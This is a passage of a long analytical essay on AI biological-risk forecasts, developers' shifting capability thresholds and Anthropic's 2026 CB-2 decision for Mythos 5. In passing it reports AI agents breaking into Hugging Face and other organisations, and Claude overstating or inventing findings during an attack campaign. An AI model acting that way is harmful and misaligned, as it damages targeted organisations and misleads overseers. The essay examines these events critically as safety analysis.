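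Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Other experts said that an attack would still require considerable expertise. The forecast therefore remains unresolved. Models supply many more of the missing steps than they did in 2023, but nobody has shown that they supply enough for an untrained person to succeed.

Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, calling biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026) because attacks could be very destructive and are very hard to defend against. He thought renting a powerful AI would give intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. If many such people had an easy way to kill millions, he wrote, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

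That last sentence is a prediction of harm with no deadline, and it depends on a kind of model that did not yet exist. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, and can do anything a person working at a computer can do. He thought it might be only a year or two away. This definition places the most serious form of the danger in a future model, so a year without harm from weaker models cannot count against the prediction. In the same essay, he also judged that current models, without safeguards, were probably approaching the point where they could take someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process. Testers can check that claim, which is close to what he had forecast in 2023.

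Amodei's next dated warning, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), was about AI systems acting on their own rather than people misusing them. He was responding to the July break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He worried that in 6–12 months a similar swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The deadline falls between March and September 2027. This is again a forecast of what AI could be able to do. He also listed bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but did not apply the 6–12 months to it.

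Amodei openly placed the danger in a future system. He granted that the July incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but argued that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could have caused a catastrophe. This argument has better support than his 2023 one because the bad behaviour had already happened, so he had to forecast only the growth in ability. In 2023 he had to assume both the ability and the people who would misuse it.

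In the same essay, Amodei applied "not yet" reasoning to the past. He wrote that calls in 2023 to pause AI development made little sense at the time, because the models were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He warned the Senate about biological weapons that same year. The two positions are compatible, because his testimony put the dangerous ability two to three years in the future. But a listener could easily have heard the testimony as a claim about the models then on sale.

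Amodei (2026) changed his account again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He rejected the picture of AI risk as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and wrote that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and testing of them. This is reasonable, and it matches the condition about guardrails in his testimony. It also means that a quiet 2027 could have three explanations: models gained the ability more slowly than he feared, the industry slowed down as he had asked, or the safeguards worked. To learn anything from such a year, someone would have to estimate beforehand how much difference the slowdown and the safeguards should make.

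Across these statements, Amodei moved from a dated claim about an ability to an undated claim about an attack, and then gave a new date to a different danger. He did not repeat "two to three years" for biology each time the period ran out. Each warning is defensible alone, but together they have become harder to score.

### From chatbots to genome models

In mid-September 2026, the New York Times published an analysis that moved the concern to another kind of AI. According to a summary by the Greek news site Enikos, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy thought that models such as Claude had not yet radically changed the level of biological risk and that their net effect so far was fairly limited. He said this could change as developers improve models designed specifically for biological research.

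A chatbot learns mainly from text, including scientific papers, so it can find and connect what scientists have already written. A genome model learns directly from DNA sequences and can pick up patterns that no scientist has described. Enikos uses the example of Evo 2, which researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute trained on sequences from millions of species. They trained it further on a family of viruses that infect only *E. coli* bacteria and are harmless to people. It produced hundreds of thousands of new genomes for viruses of this type, and 16 of them led to working viruses. The developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training.

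Other experts reasoned as Endy did that month. The retired Institut Pasteur virologist Marc Eloit, whose remarks appear in Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2*, saw nothing in Anthropic's five disclosed cases that people couldn't have done without AI, though he thought the models put the methods within reach of more people. He added that the risk of AI discovering entirely new ways to increase virulence was "very real". In the Czech press, Euro.cz's *Nové viry i toxiny už vznikají s pomocí AI* ended with a similar point but gave no date: the threats had so far caused little or no harm, and the question was how long people could rely on that.

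Two facts count against reading this shift of attention, from a system that has not caused the harm to one that might, as deferral. Endy is not known for having predicted a chatbot-assisted attack, so he has no missed date to explain. The worry about new pathogens is also older than the quiet period. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a White House briefing in spring 2023 at which the biochemist Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a box of test tubes whose contents a chatbot had helped him choose. He warned that AI would soon also design entirely novel pathogens that could evade the human immune system. Three years later, his forecast has come true only in part, because AI has designed novel viruses, but harmless ones that infect bacteria.

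The change from chatbots to genome models matters mainly because it changes the warning. Testimony in 2023 was about chatbots helping people without specialist training. A genome model mostly helps people who already know what to ask for and have a laboratory to make it, so the new warning is about different users as well as a different ability. Developers may partly close this gap. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects people to send their biology questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Until that works for beginners, a breakthrough in genome design would not show that the 2023 warning was right. Someone who believed that warning should lower her confidence in it for the years that passed without the predicted harm, and judge the new warning separately.

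The new warning is also harder to check. An expert told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2026) that scientists have no agreed way to judge how dangerous an AI-designed virus might be. "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?" he asked. Evaluators can at least compare a chatbot's answers with those of human experts.

Some experts see the danger in today's models. Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in the same analysis as Endy that current chatbots offer a malicious user much more than a search engine does, because the user can keep coming back with problems. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, was also talking about existing systems when he called in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) for denying "these extraordinarily capable models" to researchers in Russia,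 China and North Korea. These experts disagree about the present, so new evidence on today's models could settle some of their disagreement.

That same month, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety made a claim with a date. He said in The Irish Times that he and his colleagues expected "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio". Within a year, he added, there could "potentially" also be either a second attack on a company's systems as serious as the Hugging Face break-in, or an incident with a biological weapon large enough to affect a whole society. Mythos is the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had caused alarm earlier in 2026.

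Hausenloy plainly expects only the first part, a jump in ability and the alarm that would follow. He puts "potentially" before the two harms, so he will not have been wrong if September 2027 arrives without a biological incident. He has still taken more of a risk than someone who says "sooner or later", because he named a year and a type of harm, and readers can ask him afterwards how likely he had thought it was.

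### When the ability arrived in virology

Sometimes a "not yet" claim stops being true. The clearest biological case is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025. By 2023, leading models were already getting near-perfect scores on earlier tests of biological knowledge, which made those tests useless for judging such claims. The new test had 322 questions about problems that come up in laboratory work, such as why an experiment has failed, and many included images. It was designed to measure the practical knowledge that people normally acquire at the bench. Expert virologists with internet access answered an average of about 22% of the questions correctly, even though each received questions in their own specialities.

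OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 75%, o1 89% and o3 95%. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, so leading models went from the middle of the expert range to near the top in about a year. Jasper Götting, who led the work at SecureBio, told Transformer that the result initially shocked his team. He came to think that people call such knowledge "tacit" partly because nobody can hold that many scattered facts in mind without years of practice, while a language model can.

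For its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. It asked them when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test. Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030. Work with SecureBio then indicated that o3 had already reached that level in April 2025, before the institute published the study.

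The median expert also put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The ability arrived more than five years earlier than the experts predicted, so by their own estimates the annual risk should have gone up fivefold.

A fivefold increase in a small risk is hard to detect from year to year. If the annual risk of such an epidemic rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, the chance of a year without one only falls from 99.7% to 98.5%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would need to see about 57 years without such an epidemic before the lower rate became twice as likely as the higher. Over a decade, though, the chance of at least one is 14% at the higher rate and about 3% at the lower. Someone who accepts these estimates has good reason to worry and doesn't need "not yet" to explain why no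 such epidemic has happened since April 2025.

The 1.5% is an estimate rather than a measurement. Experts gave it while imagining an achievement they thought was at least five years away, and they may have pictured a world in which AI had also become more useful in other ways. One of them could now say that the test was less important than it seemed, but she would need evidence other than the lack of an epidemic. Some comes from exercises, described by Transformer, in which Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6. The models generally sped up research for experts but confused novices, because they were too agreeable, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement.

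The test result also helps distinguish good versions of "not yet" from bad ones. Presentation slides on the California State Assembly's website, which cite research from 2025, list two hypotheses about what limits misuse and rate both as likely: the models' error rate is currently too high, and users are not yet skilled at getting the relevant information out of them. Either hypothesis could be wrong without the other being wrong. The virology scores weaken the first, at least for answering questions, while the trouble novices have had with models supports the second. Someone who argued "not yet" in 2024 from error rates alone would have had to concede part of that argument in 2025.

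### What cyberattacks can tell us about biology

In computer security, AI systems that carry out attacks arrived sooner. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though it sometimes overstated or invented findings. Most of the intrusions reported in summer 2026 were of a different type. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* describes the Hugging Face break-in, in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents co-ordinated an attack, and the disclosure that Claude had breached three organisations during security evaluations. Of these cases, only the 2025 campaign was misuse, because people chose its targets.

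Some people now treat AI's progress in cyber as a preview of its progress in biology. Amodei said in June 2026, according to The Irish Times, that the industry had "the benefit of seeing the window turn on for cyber". Hausenloy's "Mythos moment for AI and Bio" relies on the same comparison. The inference has some merit, because the general models that improved at hacking also improved at answering biology questions, and in both fields ability arrived while many people were still saying it was some way off. Someone who thought a rapid jump in biological ability was unlikely should consider it more likely after seeing the jump in hacking.

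A warning about AI misuse involves more than the model's ability. A hacking agent works entirely on computers and gets feedback on each step within seconds. Biological work is slow, and the organisms are unpredictable. Lentzos and colleagues argue that living organisms can change their properties and react to how people handle them, so anyone developing a weapon faces a long process of trial and error. They consider the skill this requires a greater barrier than obtaining the material. A model could become excellent at hacking without shortening that process much.

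Cyber also differs from biology in its attackers. Criminals and intelligence services were breaking into computers in large numbers long before AI could help them, and they had money or secrets to gain, so AI had willing users as soon as it became useful. Steph Batalis told Transformer that cyber has a huge sample of successful and failed attacks to learn from, while the sample in biology is tiny. The cyber record therefore supports the claim that people who already attack often will use AI once it helps them, but it gives much less support to the claim that AI will create attackers in a field that has had very few.

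The best evidence for that claim has to come from groups that wanted mass casualties and failed. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with existential risks, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out how and where to release the gas. Transformer put the possible toll of the original plan at hundreds or even thousands of people. The cult had motive, money and trained members, but a lack of know-how kept the death toll down. Sarin is a chemical weapon, and this is only one case, but it bears on the central claim more directly than computer break-ins do.

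A forecaster who cites the cyber case as proof that the dangerous ability in biology is nearly here should also lower her confidence in the central claim more after a quiet year. The earlier forecaster was 70% sure of that claim and fell only to 65% after a quiet year, because she had given the model a 20% chance of being dangerous enough. Suppose the jump in hacking persuades her that biology will follow quickly, and she raises the 20% to 50%. Under the same simple formula, the quiet year should then bring her down to 54%.

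### Why speakers look ahead

The simplest reason for placing the danger in the next model is that it usually is more capable. The virology scores rose steadily from GPT-4o to o3. Developers also test models before release, so an employee who says the coming system is more worrying may have seen results that outsiders have not.

Warnings are also supposed to come early. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, while AI models had learned in four years to write most of the code at major AI companies. If a law takes years to pass, someone has to ask for it before the danger is visible. Down To Earth uses the analogy of home insurance, which people buy without knowing that their house will flood because waiting for the flood would cost more. The householder doesn't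 have to explain each dry year by saying that the river wasn't high enough yet, but she does need some idea of how often it floods to tell whether the premium is worth paying.

Developers have a further reason to place the danger in the next model. A company that said its current model could help an amateur kill thousands of people would have to explain why it was selling that model. If it found such an ability, people would expect it to add safeguards or withhold the model, and it could then say that the version on sale was acceptably safe. Honest and cynical developers alike would therefore tend to place the unsolved danger in a model that customers cannot use yet, so a developer's statement about where the danger lies is weaker evidence than a similar statement from someone with nothing to sell.

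Some critics suspect a commercial motive. When AI researchers and executives warned of human extinction in September 2026, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) whether it was "a ploy to hype AI powers ahead of an IPO valuation". She didn't know, but guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle. Quartz thought that *The Adolescence of Technology* read partly as a "positioning statement". In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist accused Anthropic of making strong public claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence that its models were competent at biology. A warning about the next model does advertise it, since it suggests to investors that the product will be powerful and to regulators that the company is responsible.

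The motive is plausible, but it doesn't make a warning false, and it fits some of the evidence badly. Anthropic's Fable model hands most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, according to The Irish Times, which makes the product worse for the researchers who would pay for it. The anonymous biologist complains that the restrictions at launch blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. A company interested only in publicity could have issued the warnings without the restrictions. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha considered the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position and rejected it, seeing someone who felt obliged to describe what he thought was coming. Outsiders can't determine whether the warnings are sincere, but they don't need to know that to judge the forecasts.

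Speakers face no penalty for being wrong, which is a more serious problem because it affects sincere speakers too. Warnings that rely on "could", "potentially" or "on the cusp" are too vague to be scored as right or wrong. Warning too early does little harm to a person's reputation, but giving reassurance shortly before an attack would damage it permanently, so even careful people will tend to warn early and leave out probabilities. Among the speakers discussed here, only the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave probabilities for the harm and a date for the ability. They had no model to sell, and the date they gave was too late. They expected the ability after 2030, but a model already had it in April 2025.

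## Have the capability thresholds been moved?

A forecaster can keep saying "not yet" without changing her predicted date if the definition of "dangerous" changes. The capability thresholds in developers' safety policies ought to prevent this, because the developer writes down in advance what a model would have to be able to do to count as dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 rewrite of its policy, calls these if-then commitments, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards. This commitment is much weaker if the company can move the level as models approach it.

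Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, though most of the revisions didn't change what it says about biology. OpenAI published its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The table compares who the model must help under each wording, what it must help them do, and what baseline that help is measured against. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

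| Policy | Who gets the help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Anyone | Cause a catastrophe through misuse | Search engines, textbooks |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A person with a basic technical background | Create or deploy a CBRN weapon | None given in the announcement |
| Anthropic, March 2025 (added level) | A moderately resourced state programme | Develop CBRN weapons | None given in the changelog |
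| Anthropic, February 2026, known weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe | None given |
| Anthropic, February 2026, novel weapons (CB-2) | Threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with experts | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19 | None given |
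| Anthropic, May 2026, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team that includes recent PhDs | Design and deploy a novel weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19, without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, December 2023, High | A person with basic training in the field, or an expert | Create a CBRN threat (basic training) or develop a novel one (expert) | The internet of 2021 |
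| OpenAI, April 2025, High | A person with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat | None given |

A revision raises a threshold if some model that met the old wording would not meet the new one, and lowers it if the reverse is true. A revision splits a threshold if one level becomes two. It makes a threshold more precise if the same models count as before but testers can tell more easily which ones they are. Several of the revisions did more than one of these things.

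### Anthropic's policy before Claude Opus 4

The 2023 threshold covered any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, whoever the user was. In October 2024 Anthropic changed it to cover models that could "meaningfully assist" someone with a basic technical background, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a copy of the announcement. This was much more precise, because testers can recruit people with science degrees but cannot measure catastrophic misuse in general. It also raised the threshold in one respect, because a model that helped only experts might have counted under the 2023 wording and no longer did.

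Anthropic said it made the change to match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model. All its models were still running under the ordinary safeguards at the time, so it had no awkward test result to avoid.

In the same revision, Anthropic raised a different threshold. It had planned to require stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help, but it turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made the change because it no longer believed that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for the stronger safeguards. Readers may disagree with that judgement, but they can see what changed and why.

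On 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added a second, higher CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The company said it wanted to clarify which abilities would need more than AI Safety Level 3 protections. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below, saying that abilities do not come in neat levels and that the rule added needless complexity. Nearly a year later, Transformer noted that Anthropic had still not officially defined the safeguards for level 4.

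Another revision followed on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. It did not change the thresholds, but it made the level 3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal the model. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the model's refusals across many requests) than through theft. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard days before having to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have found the argument persuasive a year earlier.

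### The 2026 rewrites

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the two CBRN thresholds with two for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's later documents call them CB-1, for known types of weapon, and CB-2, for novel ones. CB-1 still concerns users with a basic technical background, but the weapon must now have serious potential for catastrophe. CB-1 is therefore slightly harder to meet than the threshold in the 2024 announcement, which covered CBRN weapons of any size.

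The new wording lowered the higher threshold in one respect and raised it in another. The 2025 wording specified a state programme as the user, but a moderately resourced team with expert support was now enough. However, the weapon now had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. A model that helped a state programme make an ordinary biological weapon might have met the 2025 threshold but not the new one.

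Version 3.0 made a bigger change to what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Under the 2025 policy, crossing the higher threshold would have required protections beyond level 3. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as level 3, applied to a wider range of uses. The tougher standard, which includes security roughly equal to the fourth of the five levels defined by the think tank RAND, became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that standard alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that some of the new recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy. Anthropic's reason for the change was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

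This rewrite came after test results had begun to approach the limits. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Wiblin (2026) that biologists with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5 had come close to a critical mark that Anthropic set in advance. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. This doesn't show that the results caused the rewrite, which covered much more than biology. In October 2024, by contrast, the company changed its wording well before any model came near the limit.

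On 26 May 2026 Anthropic rewrote CB-2 again, in version 3.3. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is currently the main barrier to novel weapons. To qualify, a model must enable a well-resourced team to do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, without the leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. Footnotes define a well-resourced team as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.

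Two days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called this "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". In its changelog, Anthropic wrote that the update "revises" the threshold to better track the threat. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, preferred the word "revises" and argued that the new threshold is "strictly harder" to pass, because help that falls short of replacing a top specialist no longer counts.

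Mowshowitz is right that the new wording requires the model to provide more help, but he overlooks that it also lowers the required harm. The old wording required a weapon far worse than COVID-19, while the new one requires a weapon only about as bad. A model that could replace a leading specialist in making a COVID-scale weapon would therefore cross the new threshold but not the old one. In practice, this matters less than the stricter requirement for help, because when Anthropic has explained why a model falls short of CB-2, it has pointed to weak scientific reasoning and judgement and has not argued that the resulting weapon would be too small.

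Anthropic defended the word "clarification" by saying that its arguments for why earlier models had not crossed the old threshold would also show that they had not crossed the new one. But that would be true even if Anthropic had raised the threshold, since any model that fell short of the old one would also fall short of the new one. To show that the meaning stayed the same, Anthropic would have to argue that every model that met the old wording would also meet the new wording.

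A better argument for the company is that it may already have been reading "significantly help" as something like "replace an expert". When it judged in April 2026, under the old wording, that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2, it relied on the model's limitations in open-ended reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses, which are the skills of a leading specialist. If the company was already using that reading, the May revision brought the text into line with its practice. But outsiders who had relied on the published wording would have expected a lower threshold.

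A second critic, in *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, objected that Anthropic had rewritten the threshold and then skipped new tests with human participants. Anthropic's reason was that Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which had not crossed CB-2. The critic pointed out that Opus 4.8 had done better on two biological evaluations, evading DNA order screening and predicting the properties of RNA sequences. The lead on the RNA task was small, 0.786 against 0.768, and Mythos Preview was ahead on most of the other measures. The objection probably makes little difference for this model, but a company that changes a threshold's definition should expect to test its models against the new one.

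### OpenAI's "High" level

OpenAI's December 2023 framework had four levels of risk, and a model could reach High, the second from the top, in two ways. It could help someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a CBRN threat, or it could enable an expert to develop a novel one. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical. High now covered enabling novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Enabling an expert to develop a new threat counted only at Critical, and only if the threat was highly dangerous.

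The revision mainly made the threshold more precise for novices, by stating that the help must go beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021, but it raised the threshold for experts. OpenAI said High should cover abilities that amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical those that open up new ones. It also removed a clause from Critical about enabling anyone, even without training, to create a known threat. This made Critical harder to reach as well, although a model with that ability would normally still count as High.

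The timing does not suggest that OpenAI was avoiding an unwelcome announcement. It had written in February 2025 that its models were close to helping novices, and it left the part of the definition about novices roughly unchanged. In July, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as High.

Both companies therefore defined the threshold that mattered first around users with little or no training. Moulange thinks this was a mistake. He told his interviewer, Wiblin, that researchers had looked for evidence that models help novices and had not really found it, while evidence was growing that they help people with some expertise. Wiblin suggested an S-shaped curve in which complete beginners fail with or without AI, top experts can succeed without it, and the people in between gain the most. If Moulange is right, developers declared the novice threshold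 reached when the evidence for it was weak, and raised the expert threshold while evidence that models help people with expertise was getting stronger.

### How a model reaches a threshold without proof of danger

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's on ChatGPT agent both used the rule-out standard, in which doubt is enough for a threshold to count as reached. Anthropic's October 2024 policy prepared the way by requiring "an affirmative case" that each model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. Before that, the policy had relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic gave up on these because they might miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. In practice the standard works roughly as follows:

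1. The developer gives the model tasks that are easier than making a weapon, such as answering questions about virology, and decides in advance what score would be worrying.
2. If the model does poorly throughout, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability and releases it with ordinary safeguards.
3. If it does well, the developer runs harder tests, in which experts try to get dangerous help from it or volunteers plan an attack on paper.
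4. If these clearly show that the model falls short, the developer can still rule the ability out.
5. If they leave real doubt, the developer switches on the stronger safeguards, without claiming that the model has the ability.

Doubt about one model then affects how later models are classified. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that it would classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", partly because it had not ruled out CB-1 for weaker models. Some of the test results were below the marks Anthropic had set. The model scored 0.77 on one of two long virology tasks, where 0.80 counts as notable, and Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded. In a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that get past the screening of orders, it produced working designs for 2 of 10 pathogens, and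 even the lower level of concern requires all 10. But it scored 0.56 on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 0.22 for human experts.

The explanation of the lower score is plausible, but Anthropic did not say what evidence would be compelling enough to take a model back out of CB-1. The Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit to novices, might count as evidence for taking out models from mid-2025. One trial of five laboratory tasks is unlikely to settle the matter, but a developer could say what a larger trial would have to find to do so.

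Anthropic's language has also become more confident than the standard strictly allows. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed". Two months later, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, so it was treating Mythos 5 as having the ability. "Cannot rule out", "likely crossed" and "treat as having" imply different probabilities, but all lead to the same safeguards.

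When a threshold has been reached only under the rule-out standard, a quiet year afterwards is almost no evidence against the view that capable AI will lead to attacks. The forecaster in the earlier example is 70% sure of that view. If "reached" means that the model has a 90% chance of being dangerous enough, a quiet year should lower her confidence to 19% under the simple formula used earlier. If it means only that a 10% chance remains after testing, her confidence should fall to 68%, so she can keep almost all of her belief without making a mistake. The announcement also brings in new safeguards, which give her another reason to expect no attack.

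The case for the standard is still strong. Nobody can safely test whether a beginner could build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so a developer who waited for proof would be giving millions of people access to a model that might make it possible. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the burden of the safeguards, the safeguards are worth having as long as they reduce its probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. Adopting them would still be the right decision even if the model turned out not to be dangerous.

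Anthropic's activation of level 3 and OpenAI's classification of its model as High were precautions, taken because the companies could not rule out that the models could help amateurs build weapons. They don't show that AI can already do this. A speaker who cites them as if they did, and then explains the absence of attacks by saying that the models were not really capable yet, has switched from a lenient sense of the threshold (the ability cannot be ruled out) to a demanding one (the model has the ability) to protect her claim. Developers could make this switch harder by publishing, with each decision, how likely they think it is that the model has the ability.

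### The June 2026 decision on Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, two weeks after the company rewrote CB-2. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross CB-2.

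Both statements can be true under the May wording, where the test is whether the model can replace a leading specialist. They are much harder to reconcile under the February wording, where the test was whether it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with experts. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", which is close to a description of the old threshold. The only clear way to reconcile the statements under the old wording is its requirement that the weapon be far worse than COVID-19, but Anthropic did not base its decision on how harmful the weapon would be.

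Anthropic does not say when it got the results for Mythos 5, but they included several exercises with outside experts, and some had probably come in before it changed the wording on 26 May. It may have had good reasons to rewrite CB-2, since a threshold that any useful research assistant would cross isn't much use for identifying exceptional danger. But the revision came just before the first model for which it made an obvious difference.

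The most striking evidence that a threshold had been crossed came from a planning exercise on a defensive problem. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. All six pairs had Mythos 5. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility, and the graders estimated that such plans would normally have taken 40 to 95 working days.

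This is close to the CB-2 threshold, since general biologists with the model did at least as well as specialists. But there were only six pairs, and no specialist worked without the model, so the exercise can't show whether a generalist with Mythos 5 matches a specialist without it. The exercise also ended with a written plan, whereas CB-2 covers everything up to deployment.

Anthropic cited two main limitations as evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold. The model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that reviewers thought was really new. Its strategic judgement was also poor. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and continued anyway, and its timelines were optimistic, so reviewers repeatedly made it correct them. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, none of the five teams produced a plan without critical gaps. These are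 serious weaknesses in a model being judged on whether it could replace a world-leading scientist.

Anthropic's other reasons are less convincing. It argued that using the model well takes substantial expertise in science and language models. That is a good reason to doubt that a beginner could use it, but CB-2 assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, who could supply much of that expertise themselves. Anthropic also pointed out that it had not been able to test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. That leaves open whether the designs would work, but it gives no reason to think they would fail.

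A bigger problem is that Anthropic did not apply the rule-out standard to CB-2. It called Mythos 5 "near the border", thought the model might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas, and described the decision as much less clear than for earlier models. A model near the border would have failed the 2024 policy, which required a case that the model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic treated the CB-1 threshold as reached when it was in doubt, but did not do the same for CB-2. Version 3.0 permits this. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes the newer approach as placing less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk.

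The verdict made little practical difference to Fable 5's users. Anthropic added filters that restrict advanced biology and began a scheme to give vetted researchers access, which is roughly what it promises in its policy for a model that has crossed CB-2. The verdict mattered more for security. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses CB-2 should be able to argue strongly that stolen copies would not make catastrophe significantly more likely. In the June card, it admitted that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting access to the model without its safeguards, for instance by stealing it. If Anthropic had declared CB-2 crossed, it would have had to explain in its next risk report whether it met its own recommended standard, and given that admission, it probably did not.

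Anthropic set numerical marks for its automated tests, and Mythos 5 passed several of them. On the RNA task, for example, its average beat three quarters of the 57 skilled people who had attempted it. But Anthropic described these tests as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". In explaining its decision, it named no result from the exercises with people that would have counted as crossing the threshold. In Version 3.0, the company acknowledged that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would decide whether a model had passed a threshold.

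Its reasons do suggest what such a result might look like. Several teams of recent PhDs could use the model to work on harmless problems in different areas of biology, while leading specialists worked on the same problems with only the AI tools of 2023. Judges would grade the plans without knowing which team wrote them, and a laboratory would build the best designs using safe organisms. If the teams with the model matched the specialists on most of the problems, and their designs worked, it would be very hard to maintain that the model cannot replace scarce expertise. The test would be expensive and would not cover the release of a weapon, but Anthropic could set the pass mark before running it.

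In July 2026 Anthropic again placed a new model, Claude Opus 5, in CB-1 and not CB-2. People can therefore still explain the absence of attacks with novel pathogens by saying that no model has crossed the CB-2 threshold. But they need to specify which version of the threshold they mean, because Mythos 5 may already have crossed the one in force until 26 May.

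## Has the meaning of uplift been changed?

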